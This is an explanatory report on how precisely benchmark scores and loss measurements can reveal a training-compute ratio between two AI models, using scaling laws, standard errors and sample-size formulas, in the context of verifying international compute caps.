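# The smallest training-compute ratio that capability evaluations can reliably detect

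## What does it mean to detect a compute difference by testing two models?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the totals are so large, it is usually more useful to compare two models by their compute ratio, which is one model's training compute divided by the other's.

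More training compute usually makes a model more capable. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and often report the percentage of correct answers. If compute raises scores, someone who sees only two models' scores might be able to infer a difference in their training compute. How reliable that inference is depends on the ratio of the two models' compute and on what else differs between them.

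The question matters because lawmakers and treaty drafters have started to write rules in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and putting those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. The United States and China have announced nothing of the kind. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of exchanging testing practices and setting up a channel for incident alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,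 2026). Afterwards, he stressed their agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

A state that signed a cap would want to know whether its rivals were complying, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states may refuse to limit themselves without some way of checking on the others. Compute suits such checks because it is physical and countable, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board explains in *Verification of Frontier AI*. Most proposals therefore focus on finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, and the methods they list for finding hidden capacity are satellites, power readings, intelligence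 work and whistleblowers, but not test scores. Testing has the advantage that anyone with an account can question a rival's public product, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that do "unusually well for their reported compute".

A state might secretly train a model with more compute than it declared or than an agreement allowed. Under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would use 4 times the training compute of the largest legal model, and one on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would use about 5 times as much. A test that can detect only tenfold or larger differences would miss both.

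### Two questions that look like one

Whether two models differ in measured capability is a statistical question, which a tester can answer with enough test questions and a fair procedure, whatever caused the difference. To conclude that one model had more training compute, the tester must also identify the cause, so they can measure the difference precisely and still be wrong about compute.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely had less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still beat it on useful tasks such as coding and search. A tester would have been right to conclude from those tasks that the models differed, but wrong to infer that the better one had more compute.

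The difference comes from the training recipe, which is the developer's combination of architecture, data, algorithms and post-training. Post-training is the refinement that follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had new post-training methods for reasoning, and Epoch AI estimates that such methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The estimate is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. But if it is anywhere near right, a change of recipe can raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which is larger than the violations in the treaty example above.

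The ratio also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Nobody has settled whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote training data for it. The same two models, with the same scores, can have a ratio below 1 by one count and above 1 by another, so an agreement has to specify what to count before a test of compliance means much.

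### From a score gap to a compute ratio

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistical tools for evaluating language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a far larger pool that its makers could have written. A different draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 60% on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If two such models are each tested on their own draw of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2 points.

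A rule for declaring a difference can raise a false alarm, by declaring a difference where none exists, or miss a real one. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses a difference of that size one time in five. Researchers usually set the false alarm rate at 5% and power at 80%.

The smallest detectable ratio follows in three steps.

1. If the models are truly equal, the measured gap scatters around zero, and in only 5% of tests does it land more than 1.96 standard errors away in either direction. So the tester flags any gap beyond 1.96 standard errors.
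2. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short of the line half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. This is the minimum detectable effect, in points.
3. Let the slope, s, be the number of points that a score gains when training compute rises tenfold. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a ratio R adds s × log10(R) points. Setting that equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for R turns points into compute.

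The result, with SE for the standard error of the score difference and m for the multiplier 2.8, is

**smallest detectable ratio = 10^(m × SE / s)**

For a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute and the standard error of 2 points from above, the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points. Dividing by the slope gives 0.28, which corresponds to a compute ratio of 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The test would reliably detect a 1.9-fold difference in training compute between two models, provided nothing else differed between them.

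Because the error is in an exponent, doubling the standard error to 4 points, or halving the slope to 10, squares the ratio, to 3.6x. A stricter standard of proof also raises the ratio. A government that is about to accuse another of breaking a treaty may want false alarms at 1% and power at 95%; m is then about 4.2, and the ratio with the original standard error and slope rises to 2.6x. The stricter standard would reduce false accusations. If five of 100 models have a covert compute surplus just large enough to detect, a test with 5% false alarms and 80% power flags four of the five, along with roughly five of the 95 others.

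The weak point in the formula is the slope, s, because researchers have to estimate it from other models and it varies across the range of scores. On a benchmark where both models score close to zero or close to 100%, extra compute changes the score very little, so the smallest detectable ratio rises sharply. (The standard error shrinks there as well, but usually by less.) Erben and colleagues judge compute a fair predictor of performance averaged over many tasks but an unreliable predictor of performance on a single task. A wrong slope doesn't undermine the claim that two models differ, but it does distort the compute ratio inferred from the gap in their scores. For example, a tester who assumes a slope of 20 will infer a ratio of 2x from a 6-point gap, but if the true slope is 10, the ratio is 4x.

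### What more questions can and cannot fix

Two sources of error lie within the tester's control. Question noise arises because a benchmark holds only a finite sample of the possible questions. Answer noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. For one model, with K tries at each of n questions, Miller's formula for the squared standard error is

**SE² = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n**

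Repeated tries therefore shrink the second term but don't change the first. In one of Miller's examples, a tester compares two models on 198 questions. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one try per question and 7.5 with ten. Even with unlimited tries, the same formula gives about 6.6. At the invented slope of 20, these effects correspond to compute ratios of 4.6x, 2.4x and 2.1x. To detect smaller differences, the tester needs more questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap, which is a ratio of 1.4x at the same slope, takes about 969 questions in a case without answer noise.

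Both of these examples assume that the two models face the same questions, so the tester can subtract the scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting removes this shared variation. Miller finds that this cuts the variance of the difference by a third, without any extra testing, when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Other errors do not shrink as the test gets longer. Two models trained with the same recipe can score differently because their random seeds differed, which is called run-to-run variance. One model may have been tested with better prompts, more tools or more thinking time, which are choices about elicitation. The training recipes may also differ. These differences are fixed once the models are trained and the test is set up, so adding questions measures the gap between these two models under this set-up more precisely,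 including the part that compute did not cause.

If such causes typically shift the gap by 5 points in either direction, the total error is the square root of (SE² + 5²). The invented benchmark then gives the following results.

| Number of questions | Ratio detectable if only compute differs | Ratio attributable to compute with 5 points of other error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.9x | 5.7x |
| 120,000 | 1.07x | 5.0x |

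Making the test a hundred times larger helps greatly in the middle column but very little in the right-hand one. Even the right-hand column is optimistic, because it assumes that the other causes are random, favor neither model on average, and have a spread the tester knows. If the tester knows which model they favor, a correction is possible. If a rival chooses them deliberately, they are not random, and the formula's false-alarm and miss rates are no longer valid.

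### Four situations, from easiest to hardest

The easiest case is a developer comparing two of its own models, built with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The developer has the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can measure each model's loss, its average error in predicting unseen text, over as much text as it likes. On benchmarks that need no written-out reasoning, it can also read off the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which Miller recommends because it eliminates answer noise. Most of the remaining noise is run-to-run variance. Since only compute differs by design, showing that the models differ nearly establishes that compute is the cause.

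An outsider without access to the weights compares two models from one family through published scores or a paid interface. Compute is still the likely reason for a gap, though the outsider has to trust the developer's claim that the recipe was the same. The measurement is coarser because it uses benchmark answers instead of the loss, which brings back answer noise. If the developer publishes only totals, the outsider also can't subtract scores question by question. A comparison is still possible, but it needs a larger gap. Miller notes that two totals with their standard errors are enough, even from different random subsets of questions. The developer may also have tested the newer model with more generous elicitation.

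When the two models come from different developers, showing that one outperforms the other is about as easy as before, but the scores alone no longer support attributing the gap to compute. The gap also reflects every difference in data, architecture and post-training, and the slope relating scores to compute for one developer's models may not fit the other's. Testers can better isolate the effect of compute if they have disclosures about how the models were trained, or a large set of models with known compute that shows how much scores vary at a given amount.

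When testing a rival's deployed product, the tester also cannot be sure which model is answering, what hidden instructions it has been given or how much thinking time it gets. The product may not even be the largest model the rival has trained, since a developer can use a large model to teach a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party could weaken the public product until its scores fit the declared compute, or release the model at full strength and attribute its scores to better training methods, which is not an absurd claim after GPT-5. If a state trains a model in secret and never deploys it, the tester has no scores to compare.

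## How much do loss and benchmark scores change when training compute rises?

The smallest detectable ratio depends on the slope. The examples above used a made-up slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, but researchers have measured real slopes for loss, single benchmarks and indices that combine many benchmarks. Of the three, loss changes most regularly with compute, though outsiders can rarely measure it.

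### Loss

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.9, or about 15%.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained on its advice:

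**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data, and their sum is the reducible loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND.

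The constants in the original paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors in a published chart, then refitted the law. They traced the errors to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and to rounding. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

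With these constants, the reducible loss at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, comes out as follows.

1. Since C ≈ 6ND, the product ND is 1.67 × 10^24.
2. For a fixed product, loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. That happens at about 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens.
3. The model-size term is then 0.0485 nats and the data term 0.0461, so the reducible loss is about 0.095 nats.

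If the developer keeps to the best split as compute grows, both terms shrink in proportion to C^−0.178, where 0.178 is αβ/(α + β). Doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.178, or 0.884, which cuts the 0.0945 nats by 11.6%, or 0.011 nats. The total loss falls from 1.912 to 1.901, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 14.8% to 14.9%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Loss removed by doubling compute (nats) |
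|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 0.038 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 0.017 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 0.007 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so a doubling is harder to detect in a large model than in a small one. Whether a difference of 0.011 nats is detectable depends on how much loss varies between repeated training runs, which a later section covers.

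These figures depend on which constants are used. With Hoffmann's original constants, the reducible loss at 10^25 FLOP is 0.145 nats, and doubling compute removes 0.0147. A tester who measured a gap of 0.0147 nats would infer a compute ratio of 2x from the original constants and 2.6x from the new ones. Both sets are also extrapolated a long way, because a run at the top of Hoffmann's range in both model size and data would have used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 200 times less than 10^25. E is the same for two models with the same recipe and test text, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one loss from the other. Its standard error of 0.03 nats, nearly three times the effect of a doubling under the new constants, therefore matters less than its size suggests.

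A bigger problem is that developers often depart from the best split on purpose. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may train one on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law. In the 10^25 FLOP example, using a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens leaves compute unchanged but raises the reducible loss to 0.128 nats, which a model with the best split would reach with 5.4 times less compute. Meta's Llama 3-8B goes further. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, against 17 per parameter in the optimum above. A tester can reliably convert a loss gap into a compute ratio only when they know how both developers divided their compute between size and data.

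### Scores on single benchmarks

As training compute rises, benchmark scores follow an S-curve. The curve is flat near the bottom and top of the score range and steep in the middle, where models quickly become able to answer many more questions. On a multiple-choice test, the lower flat part is near the score expected from guessing. The upper flat part begins when models miss only the hardest questions and those with errors in the answer key.

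Epoch AI plotted scores against estimated training compute for models up to about January 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did no better than chance, and some did worse because they got the answer format wrong. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rose by about 17. Doubling compute therefore adds about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on MATH Level 5. If the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points, as in the earlier example, the smallest detectable compute ratio is about 2.9x on GPQA Diamond and 2.1x on MATH Level 5.

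These slopes are rough, and at least two biases push them in opposite directions. First, the compute figures are mostly estimates. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the figure for Zhipu's GLM-4 could be off by a factor of ten either way. Random errors in compute flatten a fitted line. Second, models with more compute tend to be newer and to have better training recipes, which makes the line steeper than compute alone would. For example, over three generations of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, the MATH score rose from 19% to 43% to 58% while compute rose sixfold. That is 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, three times the slope for all models together.

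Comparing models within one family should give a fairer slope. In the same data, Llama 3-8B scored 30% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3-70B scored 38% with 11 times the compute. Llama 3.1-70B scored 45% and Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with 4.8 times the compute. These pairs imply slopes of 8 and 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, somewhat below Epoch's 12. But Llama 3.1-8B scored only 25%, the same as guessing, and if it used as much compute as Llama 3-8B, the gain from it to Llama 3.1-70B implies a slope of 19. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, which is too large to tell from these families whether the true slope is nearer 8 or 19. Epoch's data also leave out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies had a usable estimate of their compute.

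### A capability index

Single benchmarks have a short useful life, and two models may have no unsaturated benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that

**score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))**

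where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the standard S-curve. (The paper writes this as σ(α(C − D)), but those letters have nothing to do with the ones in the loss law.) A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness, a, is high when the questions are all about equally hard and low when their difficulty varies widely.

The researchers then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its steepness to 1. They left training compute out of the fit, so any relationship between the fitted capabilities and compute was not assumed in advance.

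Describing each model with one number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. But on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variation on average.

To find the compute slope, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. They fitted

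**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where b reflects the quality of the recipe. The average k was 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm, or each 2.7-fold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the same kind of index in more convenient units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals 20 / 0.84, or 23.8, ECI points. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.387, original units, which is 9.2 ECI points. A doubling adds 2.8 ECI points.

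| Models used to estimate k | k | ECI points per tenfold compute | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA (the first generation) | 0.18 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 12.1 | 3.6 |

The last row is probably too high, because newer recipes inflate the apparent effect of compute. The Qwen row comes from a wider analysis that included distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output. Even among the three Llama families, the slope varies by a factor of 1.7, and each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so low. A tester who saw a gap of 5 ECI points would infer a compute ratio of 2.9x from the Llama 2 slope and 5.8x from the Llama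 3.1 slope.

Later data do not narrow the range. In the index values that Epoch AI published in September 2026, Llama 3.1-8B scores 115.4, the 70B model 125.5 and the 405B model 129.0. With the compute figures used above, the overall gain is about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, but it is nearly 10 between the 8B and 70B models and only 5 between the 70B and 405B models. For the Llama 2 family, the gain is about 13 if all four models had the same amount of training data. The index's error bars, which the next section covers, are wide enough to account for much of this variation. So 9 points per tenfold increase is a reasonable central figure, and anything from 6 to 13 is defensible.

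The index also gives a rough estimate of how compute affects the length of tasks models can complete. METR, a research organization, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon grows as e^(3.69 × capability), a fit that explains 85% of the variation. With k = 0.168, this implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long.

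### How saturation destroys resolution

A benchmark can measure capability only within a limited range. The smallest difference in capability it can detect depends on the noise in the score and the steepness, at that score, of the S-curve relating score to capability. Dividing the noise by the steepness gives the uncertainty in the estimate of the model's capability.

The slope of the standard S-curve is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. It is greatest at a score of 50% and falls to 36% of that maximum at 90% and 19% at 95%. Measurements of capability are therefore less precise near the top of a benchmark. For FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a simple fit to public index data gives an uncertainty of about ±0.75 ECI points for a model that scores 50% and about ±4 for one that scores 95%, assuming the same noise everywhere. At 9.2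 points per tenfold increase in compute, these uncertainties correspond to factors of 1.2 and 2.7 in compute.

This example is too pessimistic because it assumes constant noise, while noise also shrinks near the ends of the scale. If the noise came only from the finite sample of questions, the uncertainty at a score of 95% would be about ±1.7 instead of ±4. That is still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%. The table applies the formula from the first section to a benchmark with a peak slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute and a separate draw of 1,200 questions for each model.

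| Score of both models | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5.7 | 1.9x |
| 90% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.0x |
| 95% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.5x |

When a model already scores 99%, its score can rise by at most 1 point. The minimum detectable effect at that score is about 1.1 points, so no amount of extra compute would produce a reliably detectable improvement.

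Real scores show the same pattern. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI recorded 2% for Claude 3 Haiku and 5% for Llama 3.3 70B, although the two are nearly 10 ECI points apart. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16% and o3-mini scored 77%, with a gap of only 8 ECI points. The gap between o3, at 84%, and GPT-5, at 91%, is 5 ECI points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 ECI points, it raises the score on this benchmark by about 3 percentage points at the bottom of the range, 70 in the middle and 12 at the top. The middle figure overstates the effect of compute alone, because the models in that range also switch to reasoning, which means they work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well on such tests.

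*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer distinguish the top-performing models. Many familiar benchmarks are saturated by that definition, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which the leading systems have nearly identical scores. Some much harder benchmarks are saturated too. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached.

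For the strongest models of late 2026, the usable slope is mostly found on tests other than short text questions with easily checked answers. Tests of visual and spatial reasoning are one candidate. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI laid out the labeled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%, close to the steepest part of an S-curve. But one piece of furniture is too little for a benchmark, and testers also need to measure how scores on such tests rise with compute. The recent work in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection updated to November 2026, covers chips, spending and data centers but contains no newer estimate of points per tenfold compute.

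Compute differences are easier to detect between weaker models, because a benchmark that is useless at the frontier can still have a steep slope lower down. This applies to models near the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about four times that much compute, scored 53% on OTIS Mock AIME, in the steepest part of the range. A model trained at the cap with the same recipe should be about 5.5 ECI points lower, and models at roughly that level (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max) scored 16%. Those two are not reasoning models, so the real gap would probably be smaller than 37 points, but it would still be large. As recipes improve, models at the cap will score above this range too, and testers will have to use harder questions.

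### Reinforcement-learning compute

All the slopes so far mainly describe pre-training. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of post-training in which a model attempts problems and is trained to favor the behavior that led to correct answers. RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

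Compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL) can raise scores much more than the same amount spent on pre-training. DeepSeek built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.7 ECI and V3 at 133.1. On the average Llama pre-training slope, that 6.6-point gap would correspond to about five times the compute. But the RL stage for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, took only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, which on the same slope would add about 0.15 points. Part of R1's gain comes from its longer reasoning before each answer.

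Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how performance depends on RL compute. They trained mostly on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. The results fit an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. For example, if RL can raise a score by at most 30 points and B is 1, going from C_mid to ten times C_mid adds 12 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 2.4.

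The law predicts well within a single recipe. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, stayed close to the prediction. But the ceiling, A, changes between recipes. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, a 9-point gain that a tester could easily mistake for the effect of more training. The team also measured compute in GPU-hours, while legal thresholds are set in FLOP. One of its improvements let the model reach the same ceiling sooner partly because chips sat idle less, which saved GPU-hours without necessarily saving FLOP.

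In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such laws hold outside the training subject. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some coding problems, then fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over that range. When the team continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up on mathematics benchmarks and on the average across benchmarks, but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

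A tester would need to know which of these shapes applies before converting a score gap into a ratio of RL compute, and a doubling of compute is too small a range to show which one does. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

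## How small a gap between two finished models can test questions resolve?

The slope gives the gap, in points, that a compute ratio should produce. Whether a tester can detect that gap depends on its standard error, the other term in the formula. If both models are finished and the prompts and settings are fixed, this error comes only from question noise and answer noise. More testing reduces both, so this is the best case for the tester.

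### Subtracting question by question

Giving two models the same questions cancels part of their question noise, as the first section explained, but not their answer noise, because each model's lapses are independent of the other's. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much noise is left. He compared all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks, using millions of scored answers, and found a simple rule for tests marked right or wrong:

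**standard error of the gap ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)**

This is the first section's formula for a single model's score, with N questions and one try at each. With paired questions, the gap between two models is therefore about as uncertain as either score alone. Comparing totals without pairing the questions makes the gap √2 times as uncertain.

Wang explains the rule with a model of question difficulty in which most questions are answered correctly either nearly always or almost never. For a model that scores 50%, the variance of one answer is 0.25. Half of that comes from which question the tester picked and half from the model's inconsistency. Subtracting the scores of two similar models removes the variance from the choice of question, but the variance from each model's inconsistency remains, and together these add up to 0.25.

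Someone with only two published totals can use the rule to estimate how precisely a paired comparison would measure the gap, provided that both models answered the same questions. One exception is multiple-choice tests where models score near chance. Their lucky guesses fall on different questions, so the standard error is closer to the unpaired value.

A tester can reduce the error further by having each model answer every question many times and averaging the results. HumanEval, the programming test mentioned above, has only 164 questions. The first two columns of figures are Wang's, for models that score about 50%. The last two come from the formula in the first section, with its invented slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute.

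| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap that counts as significant (points) | Gap detected 80% of the time (points) | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only, one try | 6 | 12 | 17 | 6.9x |
| Totals only, many tries | 4 | 8 | 11 | 3.6x |
| Paired questions, one try | 4 | 8 | 11 | 3.6x |
| Paired questions, many tries | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 | 1.4x–1.9x |

Developers often use only the test in the top row. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives 95% intervals of about ±7 points on HumanEval, and Wang points out that many of its comparisons show gaps smaller than the 10 points needed to distinguish two models with such intervals. Meta already had the data for a more sensitive test, since its models had answered the same questions.

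His other example uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two training runs started from the same saved model, and one stayed ahead of the other throughout. When only total scores were compared, the lead could not be distinguished from noise. Comparing the models question by question put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5, and a lead that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. Answer noise in this pair was about six times the remaining question noise, so averaging five results should shrink the standard error by a factor of 2.1, which matches the rise from 1.7 to 3.5.

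That pair was unusually favorable because the two models had a common ancestor, so almost exactly the same questions were hard for both. Between the finished models that Wang tested on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, answer noise was only about twice the remaining question noise, which made it four fifths of the total variance. Even unlimited tries would shrink the standard error by a factor of only 2.2. A tester comparing a rival's model with a domestic one should expect a factor closer to this.

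Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, is a poor substitute for repeated tries because it can turn answer noise into question noise. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but at 0.2 most of it was question noise. Miller explains that at zero temperature, a model that would otherwise get a true/false question right 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. If difficulty is spread evenly, this triples the question variance, which repeated tries can't reduce.

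Averaging can also give high confidence in a difference that matters little. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has a 90% chance. Their average scores differ by 30 points, but if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both will score almost 100%. Post-training that only makes a model more consistent can therefore produce a large, statistically significant lead in average score.

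### How many questions a given ratio requires

Miller's sample-size formula combines these sources of noise:

**n = m² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²**

The number of questions is n, and δ is the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, as a fraction. The multiplier m is 2.8, as before. The question variance that remains after pairing is ω². The two models' answer variances are σ_A² and σ_B², and K_A and K_B are the numbers of tries. With one try each, Wang's rule replaces the whole bracket with p(1 − p). Replacing δ with s × log10(R), where s is the slope as a fraction, gives the number of questions needed to detect a compute ratio R:

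**n ≈ m² × p(1 − p) / (s × log10(R))²**

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and its slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. For two models scoring near 50%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/198), or 3.6 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 9.9 points, which corresponds to a compute ratio of 6.7x. With 5,000 comparable questions, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.0 points and the compute ratio 1.5x.

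The first figure, 6.7x, is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. It would rise to 15x, with a standard error of 5.0 points, if the two models did not tend to miss the same questions. It would rise to 13x if scores increased by 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, as the Llama pairs in the previous section suggested.

The table shows how many questions other ratios require, again for scores near 50% and a slope of 12. The last column assumes that answer noise makes up four fifths of the variance, as on MATH500.

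| Compute ratio to detect | Questions needed, one try each | Questions needed, 16 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 140 | 35 |
| 5x | 280 | 70 |
| 3x | 600 | 150 |
| 2x | 1,500 | 380 |
| 1.5x | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 1.2x | 22,000 | 5,400 |
| 1.1x | 79,000 | 20,000 |

Sixteen tries per question cut the number of questions needed by a factor of four but quadruple the number of answers, from 1,500 to about 6,000 per model for a ratio of 2x. This is worthwhile when good questions are scarcer than computing time, as they usually are in graduate-level science. The shortest tests in the last column are less reliable than they look, because the normal approximation behind the formula is shaky with 35 questions.

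A test needs many questions even when they are hard. Wang found that when the best model usually solved a problem, much weaker models also solved it occasionally in 1,000 tries, so solving one very difficult problem does not necessarily prove more than answering 50 easy ones. Current models are also inconsistent enough that one may beat another on two hard questions but lose to it on two easy ones.

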